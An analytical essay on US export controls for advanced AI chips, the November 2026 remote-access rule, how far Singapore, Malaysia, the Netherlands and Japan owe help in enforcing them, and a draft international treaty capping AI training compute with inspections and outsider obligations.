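Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has required licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. It also controls exports of the machines that make such chips. The rules can cover a chip that a foreign factory makes with American technology, and a covered chip stays covered wherever it goes, even inside a foreign-made server. The bureau therefore claims authority over a sale of these chips between a Malaysian company and a Singaporean one.

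Since 2023 the licence requirement has also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Quartz (2026) reported that the bureau repeated this in May 2026 guidance, amid doubts about Chinese AI companies operating in places such as Malaysia.

The American controls on AI chips are all unilateral. A company in Singapore that breaks them may face American penalties, but Singapore itself breaks no international obligation if it takes no action against the company.

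### The rule of November 2026

The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets the computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. Accounts of its date differ because the bureau announced it on 15 November, filed it for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect.

Anyone who sends the controlled chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within those countries, now needs an American licence. The bureau says the five countries present a higher than normal risk that chips will be passed on to prohibited buyers. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets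 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must identify the parties, the product, its processing power and the quantity.

The United Arab Emirates got easier terms. Suppliers need a licence unless the transaction involves only entities that Washington has approved in advance, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. When a licence is required, officials presume they will grant it, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), which connects the exception to a separate July 2026 rule on favourable treatment for the Emirates. Officials review applications for the other five countries case by case, without that presumption.

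The control on data centres applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres that share work count as one.

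This second control also applies to American companies, so a data centre in Malaysia that rents capacity above the limit to a Chinese developer needs a licence whoever owns it. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

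Companies do much of the checking. An exporter must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not give enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning and resolve it before selling. In effect, the United States gets the third level of help, information, from private companies without asking their governments for it.

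American law may not support all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The bureau now says that its older rules already required a licence when a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's compute remotely. If that is correct, some of the renting that looked lawful before November was not. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. A foreign government could reasonably hesitate to enforce a rule whose legal basis American courts have not yet tested.

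The rule also pressures governments directly. The bureau says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It may also blacklist companies. When it reviews licence applications for the five countries, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its officials coordinate with American officials. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules, this approach uses access to something other states want to influence them, but here one government decides who gets it.

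### What Singapore has agreed to do

On 18 February 2025, members of Singapore's parliament asked whether companies were using the country to get around the American controls. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry published the answers in *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). Tan said that Singapore enforces its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which makes it a crime to export, tranship or broker listed goods without a permit. The list follows those of four groups of supplier countries: the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and related technology, the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Singapore also applies UN sanctions, as every UN member must.

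Singapore follows the four groups' lists without belonging to any of them, so its objection to enforcing the American chip controls can't simply be that it never joined. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave a better reason. He said there are some 200 countries, and each could issue its own export rules. A trading hub that enforced one country's rules would have to explain why it did not enforce another's. He also wanted to be able to say the same thing in Beijing and in Washington.

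The two ministers expected companies to take foreign controls into account where these applied, and said that Singapore would not let anyone use its good name to deceive others. Later statements have added more practical help without changing the legal position.

| Date | Statement | Level of help |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. | Denies a duty at level 2 |
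| February 2025 | It does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade such controls. | Level 1, and level 2 where the company also breaks Singaporean law |
| February 2025 | Its customs service helps American investigations where appropriate and where its law permits. | Level 3 |
| April 2026 | It will investigate and enforce only breaches of its own laws. | Limits what it will do at level 2 |
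| 17 November 2026 | It can facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use the chips. | Level 3 |
| 24 November 2026 | It is working on information sharing and on a way for the United States to "do its own enforcement". | Level 3, in support of American action at level 2 |

Nothing on this list reaches the fourth level. Singapore has not offered to impose costs on China or on Chinese companies for obtaining chips.

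The gap at the second level is narrower than it sounds. In late February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three people with fraud over the stated destination of imported servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. The case rested on Singaporean law. That April, the trade ministry and the customs service also advised companies on complying with controls on advanced chips. But a company that told the authorities the truth about where its chips were going might break no Singaporean law, even if the sale was illegal in the United States. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) strongly indicates that American officials would be responsible for pursuing such a case.

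Prime Minister Lawrence Wong tried to bridge this gap in a statement on 24 November, hours after the United States moved to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. The move also covered six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and was made because of the risk that the companies would divert advanced technology. International law does not let one state's officials enforce its laws on another's territory without permission. Singapore can give that permission, as it did for the American check on Megaspeed in June 2025, and so help the United States enforce its rule without adopting it. Singapore can also withdraw the permission, which it could not easily do with a treaty obligation.

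Singapore also asked the United States for information, but "not all of it was forthcoming", Wong says in The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said Singapore had begun investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only around June that the American bureau was interested in it too. The American server maker Supermicro, which Singapore believed was involved in the transactions, gave Singapore's investigators very little help, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Teo acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. Still, a government that asks others to share information has weaker grounds to complain about their efforts if it withholds what they need.

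None of the published trade figures measures how many chips reach China through Singapore. Nvidia's figure of 22 per cent is the share of its revenue billed to customers in Singapore. Singapore's re-exports of integrated circuits rose 73.1 per cent in the year to October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*, but they include many ordinary chips that the American controls do not cover. Wong told reporters that the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use advanced chips. He was less confident about chips that companies there buy for use elsewhere, which American investigators most want to trace.

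### Malaysia, the Netherlands and Japan

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore at the second level. Since July 2025 it has required companies to obtain a permit before they export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. A company that does so without a permit breaks Malaysian law, so the authorities can act without enforcing an American rule. When the new American rule came out, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators in Malaysia should comply with it, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

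Malaysia's reasons appear to be mostly commercial. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment as a regional data centre hub since 2021, and most of those data centres would be worth little without American chips. In October 2025 it also signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it promised to align with American export controls. If such a promise is in force, the country that made it owes help. That duty comes from the agreement, so a neighbour that gained just as much but signed nothing would not share it.

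The Netherlands and Japan matter because their companies build the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. It has never shipped one to China because it has no Dutch licence for it. In 2023, after talks with Washington, the Dutch and Japanese governments added controls on less advanced equipment. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands began to require them for some of ASML's older machines in September. Neither government named China in its rules. A year later the Netherlands extended its controls to two more ASML models that the United States had been controlling, so that ASML would apply to the Dutch government for licences instead.

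This is help at the second level, and it has probably done more to restrict China than anything Singapore could do. But the Dutch and Japanese governments decided for themselves what their companies may sell, so it is not quite enforcement of American law. Dutch ministers gave their own reasons, including the risk that the machines would serve military purposes. In December 2024 the United States in turn exempted both countries from a new American rule on foreign-made equipment. Both are also American allies and have more reason than Singapore to see Chinese military strength as a threat.

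A state can help enforce American chip controls without conceding that it must. Singapore could put AI chips on its own control list, as Malaysia in effect has. No principle of international law prevents this, though it would weaken Singapore's claim to treat Beijing and Washington alike.

### Two benefits that are easy to confuse

American officials can point out that Singapore gains whatever safety follows from China having less compute, as well as access to American chips, which it wants for its own companies, data centres and public services.

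Only the safety that the controls bring can support a duty of fairness like the one that applied to German disarmament, where other states benefited from the restriction itself. Singapore's access to chips comes from trade with the United States, and it would have that access, perhaps with less paperwork, if Washington restricted nobody. Its companies also pay full price for the chips, and a buyer who has done so does not usually owe the seller help in keeping other customers out.

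The United States may still attach conditions to its sales. A company that buys chips on the understanding that it will not pass them on breaks a promise if it does. A government could make a similar promise in return for easier licences. Until it does, the risk of losing access to chips gives it a prudential reason to help, as the Singaporean ministers said. Balakrishnan told parliament that Singapore needs advanced chips "for our own purposes" and therefore has to watch the rules of the countries that make them. Teo spoke of keeping "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, and said that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore.

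It is harder to say whether Singapore gains the relevant kind of safety, and its government has not claimed that it does. China is a large trading partner, and Chinese companies have been customers of the region's data centres. On 17 November Wong also said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Singapore belongs, agreed with a Chinese proposal to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. A government that expected to be much safer if China fell behind in AI would be unlikely to welcome that. Of the five conditions for a duty of fairness, the hardest for Washington to meet here is that the state has accepted the benefit or cannot do without it. Japan would find it harder than Singapore to say that it gains nothing.

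### The security case for helping

The best argument for helping is based on the harm that the compute could do, and it applies even if Singapore has gained nothing. According to the bureau's rule, advanced AI can help develop weapons of mass destruction and more effective conventional weapons, and can support espionage, attacks on computer networks and disinformation. Many of the people at risk would live in South-East Asia, where several countries have territorial disputes with China, and where ports, banks and power systems depend on networks that an attacker could disable.

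The argument is stronger for chips than for tanks, because a tank that reaches the wrong army can still be destroyed later. Once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the model at almost no cost, and confiscating the chips will not undo the training. So a control on compute has to work before or during training, while the chips are in a building that has an owner and is under a government's jurisdiction. Chips are also much easier to control than software, because they are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. If a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia is supplying a dangerous project, the local government may be the only one able to enter and stop it.

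Singapore would not have to give up much to help enforce the controls. It would have to check the largest customers of a small number of data centres and refuse a few of them, but nobody is asking it to end its trade with China. If a government knew that a workshop on its territory was making parts for a weapon that threatened its neighbours, few people would accept the lack of a treaty as an excuse for doing nothing. A state owes this kind of duty to the people in danger, much as a bystander has a duty to a child he can pull out of a pond. The duty would therefore hold even if the United States had behaved badly.

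I would be a mistake to dismiss this as a cover for commercial rivalry.

 

The argument supports less than the American rule requires, however. It justifies stopping compute likely to serve a dangerous project, but most of what Chinese companies rent probably serves ordinary ones. The rule partly addresses this by exempting recommender systems, but it still sorts customers mainly by where their headquarters are. A rule based on danger would depend on what a customer was training and would apply to American and Singaporean customers too. Singapore could fully accept the security case and conclude that it owed the world a rule of that kind, along with prompt help whenever Washington produced evidence about a particular customer.

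Wong's own remarks tend to support this. On 24 November he called for a stronger global framework so that people never lose control of powerful autonomous systems, and said that neither the United States nor China could decide alone how to govern AI.

### China's missing consent and America's own sales

China never agreed to go without the chips. This is legally decisive, because it means a host state is not helping China break a commitment. Resolution 1540 does not require host states to enforce the American controls either, since it concerns only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

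The moral objection to the American controls is weaker than the objection to the restrictions on Germany after 1919, which stopped it from building an air force even with its own steel in its own factories. The United States is refusing to sell China advanced chips, which China has no general right to buy. Refusing to sell advanced technology to a military rival does not obviously wrong the rival. That claim becomes more doubtful as the controls extend to goods that foreign companies make and services that they sell from their own buildings.

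American sales to China are a more serious problem for the argument. In early December 2025 President Trump announced he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse such exports and introduced case-by-case review. Between December 2025 and May 2026 Washington approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers.

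The figure counts approvals, so it does not show how many chips arrived. The H200 has about the same processing score as the H100. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would provide nearly 1,200 times the compute at which a foreign data centre now needs a licence to serve Chinese companies.

The US government can reply that a licence lets officials vet the buyer and attach conditions, and that they still refuse by default to license the most advanced chips for China. Chips that reach China without a licence bypass these controls. The November rule fits this policy because it requires licences for remote access rather than banning it.

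But this means that other countries would be helping to protect Washington's power to decide how much compute China gets, and on what terms, rather than a fixed limit on Chinese compute. If Singapore turned away Chinese companies, it might lose customers who then bought licensed chips from Nvidia, with a quarter of the price going to the US Treasury. On paper, H200s bound for Singaporean and Chinese companies can now both face case-by-case review. Washington is asking others to make sacrifices for a limit that it has relaxed to suit itself, as Britain did after its naval agreement with Germany in 1935.

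The exemption for American companies adds to the complaint. The bureau could reply that it has more power over American companies and so less reason to worry about them. That may well be true, but their Singaporean competitors still bear the burden of a restriction they had no part in making.

### Pressure from Beijing

A government or company that helps the United States enforce its chip controls may face consequences in China. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibits organisations and individuals from carrying out or helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those harmed can sue in Chinese courts. In May 2025 the Chinese commerce ministry warned that the law could apply to anyone who followed American guidance against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

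A data centre operator with business in both countries could therefore lose its American chips if it kept a Chinese customer and face a Chinese lawsuit if it dropped the customer. This risk does not excuse a company that deceives its supplier, but it makes help at the second level more burdensome. A fair account of what Singapore owes has to include that burden, because the United States would be asking Singapore to accept the risk.

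China also has export controls. In July 2023, soon after the Dutch and Japanese decisions, it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, would require licences. In October 2026 it published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. If host states had a general duty to enforce the export rules of whichever country supplied a technology, Singapore would have to enforce Beijing's rules as well as Washington's, and might have to apply both to one data centre. Two countries' rules would be enough to cause this problem, so Balakrishnan's remark about 200 countries is less evasive than it can sound.

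Washington could make its request easier to accept by promising steady supplies of chips to countries that check their data centres, sharing what it knows about suspect buyers, and applying the same licence terms to American and local companies. On 17 November, Singapore and the United States agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for trusted access, The Straits Times reported. Under the published rule, cooperating does not guarantee that Singapore will join the countries whose companies need no licence.

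## A shared limit on AI computing power and the states outside it

No international agreement limits how much compute anyone may use to train an AI model. American chip controls restrict China but don't limit what American developers can build. Researchers have proposed a shared limit that would bind both countries, and this would change what the two could fairly ask of other states.

In late 2026 the United States and China were discussing AI, but not a limit on computing power. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reported that the American trade representative, Jamieson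 Greer, said the talks had not covered sales of advanced chips.

Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and added that American companies still needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement. It also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

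### What the fullest proposal would restrict

The most complete proposal is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building one until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

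Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which inspectors can estimate from the chips involved and how long they ran.

| Size of training run | Rule for parties |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Report it in advance. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it. |
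| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Prohibited above 10^23 operations |

The ceiling is lower than the amount of computation some developers had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones with as much computation.

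The parties would track chips to enforce the ceiling. Each party would have 120 days to place every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to such a facility. The parties would prohibit research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because developers could otherwise build increasingly capable models under the same ceiling.

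An Executive Council would run the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections and adjusts the thresholds. Other parties could suggest amendments, but these would take effect once the Council's members agreed to them. A third country that joined could therefore be bound by a rule it had never voted on.

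### What parties would do about outsiders

Under Article I, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent non-parties from developing superintelligence. A party could meet this duty by not impeding those measures, which is the first level of help. The draft encourages parties to help detect dangerous projects in outside countries but does not oblige them to.

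The parties' duties over trade are firmer. They could sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to an outsider only with authorisation, which would be refused by default. An outsider could still rent chips in a party's data centre, where monitors would check that it was not training anything prohibited. Scher and colleagues expect that access to chips and the influence of the two founders would bring in nearly every state, and that sanctions could persuade some of the rest.

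This is the same access condition that the chemical weapons and nuclear trade rules use, applied to a much more valuable good. Its weakness is that most of the supply comes from outside the two founding countries. The main suppliers include ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two of the three companies that produce the specialised memory in AI chips are South Korean. Washington and Beijing could credibly threaten to cut off outsiders only if Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea were already cooperating.

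Article XII permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including computer sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. A party could take them against any state, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that the state was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence. Another clause creates a presumption that any unauthorised training above the draft's limits has that aim. A state outside the agreement that trained a model with 2×10^24 operations, fewer than DeepSeek-V3 took, could therefore become a target even though it had never accepted the limit.

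No party would have to carry out such an attack or impose sanctions. The others would only promise not to retaliate against a party that acted within the rules. Members can hardly claim that fairness requires an outsider to impose sanctions when their own agreement leaves sanctions optional.

### Why one outsider matters

Suppose a state outside the agreement has one data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations per second in a common number format, but in practice training uses only part of that speed. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, the data centre performs

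10,000 × 4×10^14 = 4×10^18 operations per second

and reaches the draft's ceiling in

10^24 ÷ (4×10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

Scher and colleagues get 1.2 days for the same data centre because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format, in which the chip runs faster.

| H100-class chips | Time to 10^24 operations at 4×10^14 each per second | Time on the draft's assumptions |
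|---|---|---|
| 16 (the largest unmonitored cluster) | About 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Just under 3 hours |

In a year, the outsider's 10,000 chips could perform about 126 times as many operations as the ceiling allows for one model. At the draft's 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 chips, all 10,000 would cost a little over $300 million, which many governments could afford.

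A single training run slightly above the ceiling would probably do no harm, since dozens of models had already passed it without disaster. The danger is that an outsider could keep going after everyone else had stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

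An outsider could also break up the agreement before training anything. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a non-party that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The parties might then want to withdraw to stay ahead. Because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months, he recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, whereas the draft requires twelve. Shorter notice would reassure members that they could respond in time, but it would also make leaving easier.

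How many outside states matter depends on how high the ceiling is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two proposals that would prohibit training only above 10^27 operations. The same 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach that figure, so a single medium-sized data centre would matter much less. But the higher ceiling would let every member train far more powerful models.

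Better training methods have the opposite effect. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. If that continued, in two years about 1,100 chips could do what takes 10,000 today. Members would then have to worry about many more outsiders, whose data centres would be much harder to find.

### Which checks need the host state

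Satellites can find a large data centre without anyone's permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, because such facilities need unusually large cooling equipment for their size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single test, in which a program examining satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a data centre of any size is harder to find if a government hides it.

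Sales records help too, but to get them the members need the cooperation of chip suppliers rather than the host. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred data centres of the size in the example.

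Members need an outside state's permission to fly surveillance aircraft over its territory, and they need its power companies' records to check electricity use. They need the state's help most to learn what its chips are doing, because the data traffic that distinguishes training from other work stays inside the data center. A satellite may show that the state has 10,000 chips, but not whether they are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions.

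Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for large AI projects. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and two rely on whistleblowers and interviews with staff. The sixth, national intelligence, is the only one they say a state may be able to carry out alone, but other countries would find its results harder to check. They warn that a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until engineers develop them much further. For now, members would depend heavily on on-site inspectors, whom only the host can admit.

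The research ban creates a different need for cooperation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that governments could regularly interview AI researchers about their work, but researchers could avoid this by moving to a country that refused to take part. A state with no data centres could therefore weaken the agreement by admitting them.

### What four kinds of outsider would owe

A state outside the draft agreement would have no legal duty to help enforce it unless it accepted one, for example as a condition of renting chips. Limits on training compute are not part of customary international law, let alone a peremptory norm. If an outside state let a company from a member country carry out a prohibited training run on its territory, it would not be complicit under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, because it could lawfully do the same run itself.

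One possible exception is the rule from the *Corfu Channel* case, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states. A government with good evidence that a project in one of its data centres could soon kill large numbers of people abroad would struggle to argue that this rule did not apply. But its duty would concern that project, and a harmless run would not trigger it merely by exceeding 10^24 operations.

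Fairness gives outside states a stronger reason to help enforce this agreement than to help enforce the American chip controls. Under the draft, the United States and China would stop their own large training runs, admit each other's inspectors and pay the agreement's regular budget. If the draft's account of the danger is correct, the benefit is human survival, which is indispensable to every state in a way that German disarmament was not to Bolivia. The fairness of the terms is more doubtful because two governments would control them.

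The conclusions below apply if the danger is serious and both founders keep to the limit themselves. If the founders broke the limit, outsiders would owe them nothing on grounds of fairness.

The Netherlands is the obvious model for a state that makes chip-manufacturing equipment. A machine can produce chips for much longer than the few years a chip is useful, so one sale to the wrong buyer could do lasting damage. Licensing is fairly easy because the maker has few customers and usually knows who they are. The maker would still lose business, because the draft allows the Council to cap chip production. The members should cover part of that loss if it exceeds the maker's fair share.

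**A state that rents out data centres.** A shared ceiling would largely answer Singapore's objections to the American controls, because it would apply to American, Chinese and local customers alike. If a host refused a prohibited run, the customer could not take it to a competitor in a member country, where it would also be prohibited. The host could reasonably keep serving everyone else.

**A state with its own advanced AI developers.** This state would have to restrain itself before anyone asked it to police others, and it would give up more than the other three. Scher and colleagues suggest that states with significant power or influence over AI might join the Council, but they do not promise them seats. If the founders denied this state a say, it could fairly reject their terms. It should then name the limits it would accept for everyone and hold its own developers to them, rather than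 use the dispute as an excuse to get ahead.

The people of a state with almost no compute would gain as much from avoiding a catastrophe as anyone else, but the state has little to contribute. It can refuse to harbour smuggled chips or prohibited research, but it may not have officials who could recognise either, so the members should pay for the necessary training and inspections.

| Level of help | Equipment maker | Data-centre host | State with AI developers | State with almost no compute |
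|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not assisting evasion | Yes. Its machines could supply evaders for years. | Yes. It would otherwise profit from runs that members had given up. | Yes. It should not take in projects that members have stopped. | Yes. This costs it almost nothing. |
| 2. Stopping its own firms and territory from being used | Yes, by licensing each machine, with help to cover unusually large losses. | Yes, for training above the ceiling. Other customers do not threaten the limit. | Yes, if it has a fair say in the rules. Until then, it owes the restraint it would ask of everyone. | Yes, through a basic law that members help it apply. |
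| 3. Sharing information and admitting inspectors | Yes, mainly sales and delivery records, which show where new chips could appear. | Yes. Only the host can let inspectors see how customers use the chips. | Yes, if inspection is mutual and protects trade secrets. | Only where there is credible evidence about a particular site or project. |
| 4. Imposing costs | No. Refusing sales already costs it a good deal. | No. Members have no duty to impose sanctions either. | No. It should not have to punish others under rules it did not help write. | No. It has too little trade to influence anyone. |
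| 5. Using force | No. It can help more by withholding machines. | No. It can shut down a local project under its own law. | No. An attack could start a war between advanced powers. | No. It has neither the means nor a duty to try. |

In an emergency, an outsider might owe more than the table shows. If a catastrophe were close and the equipment maker could prevent it by refusing to service a customer's machines, it should refuse, even if others had not done their share.

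### Objections and the authors' replies

Many governments would object to two powers writing rules for everyone. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that a small Council could respond quickly as the technology changed. They also expect the Council to expand and would let it invite other parties to its discussions. These reasons support giving the two countries a large role, but they don't explain why the two should be able to amend the treaty without anyone else's vote. The draft compares the Council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board has 35 members. Requiring broader consent to amendments, while leaving urgent technical changes to the Council, would answer much of the objection.

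Outsiders would also lose access to useful AI. The authors answer that people could still run existing models, that the agreement would encourage specialised work in fields such as medicine, and that any state could regain access to chips by joining. Renting would also remain possible, although they write in their commentary that members could ban it later.

The draft's trade rules go further than this reply suggests. They require authorisation to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including chips that have nothing to do with AI. Read literally, this covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A shortage of these processors would hurt people who pose no danger, and the members have not shown why they need that much control. Nozick argues that people who forbid others to take risks must compensate them. His argument supports a better approach,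 in which members would guarantee outsiders affordable access to the AI services that members still run.

A government may not believe in the danger. The authors concede that experts disagree, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They add that a halt would reduce other risks, such as mass unemployment and engineered diseases.

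Their reply works well when the help required is small. A government that put the chance of extinction at only one in a hundred would still have good reason to let inspectors visit a few large data centres. The reply works less well for a halt lasting decades, which could mean forgoing new medicines and growth that poor countries need. A state that puts the danger near zero could reasonably judge that the limit does it more harm than good. Members could then argue that the state has no right to risk other people's lives, but they would have to rely on the evidence of danger, since they could no longer say it was taking a benefit without contributing.

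The provision on force has the weakest legal basis. The draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. Training a model, however recklessly, is not an armed attack, and a government doing it may have no hostile intent. The parties' promise to treat a strike as lawful could not remove an outside state's right to be free from attack, because that state never agreed to it. Even between members, a treaty cannot set aside the peremptory ban on aggression.

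Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against weapons programmes, as in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and that written rules would deter rogue projects and restrain abuse. Such cases show that governments are willing to use force this way, but do not make it lawful. The draft contains real restraints, including requirements of necessity and proportionality and a ban on taking territory. But the Council that reviews each strike decides by consensus, so it could not find against an American or Chinese strike without the agreement of the country that carried it out.

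Leaving force out entirely also creates a practical problem. Barnett, who helped write the draft, thinks that members could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force, unless those states acquired too many untracked chips. Without the threat of force, members would depend more on denying them chips early. That would make the help of equipment makers and data-centre hosts more important, and give members a reason to offer them good terms.

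### If the Security Council adopted the limit

A binding Security Council resolution would turn some of these duties of fairness into law, even for UN members that had refused to join the agreement. The Council would have to find that uncontrolled AI training threatened the peace. At least nine of its fifteen members would have to vote for the resolution, with no veto from Britain, France, Russia or either founder.

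An outsider's duties would then depend on the resolution's wording. If it were modelled on Resolution 1540, states would have to control chip exports and prohibit large training runs on their territory, which is the second level of help. A stronger text could require them to admit inspectors or apply sanctions. It could also authorise force, which would remove the main legal objection to a strike within its terms. Even then, other states would probably have no duty to take part, since in practice the Council has authorised willing states to fight rather than ordered them to.

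A Security Council resolution would give the limit legal authority without making its terms fair. States outside the agreement could make the same complaint that India and Pakistan made about Resolution 1540, and with more force, because this rule would restrict a technology that hospitals and businesses use every day. They should be especially wary of any clause binding them in advance to whatever ceiling the agreement's two founders later chose. The Council could instead approve each major change itself, or set a date on which the limit would lapse unless members renewed it. An end date could lead to disputes over whether the limit was still in force, as has happened with the Iran sanctions.

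The Security Council could not easily act if the United States or China broke the limit, because each could veto sanctions against itself. The two would still have to rely on watching each other and on each one's threat to resume training if the other broke the limit.

Taiwan would need a separate arrangement in any case. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member, and China claims it as part of its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement Taiwan has for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.
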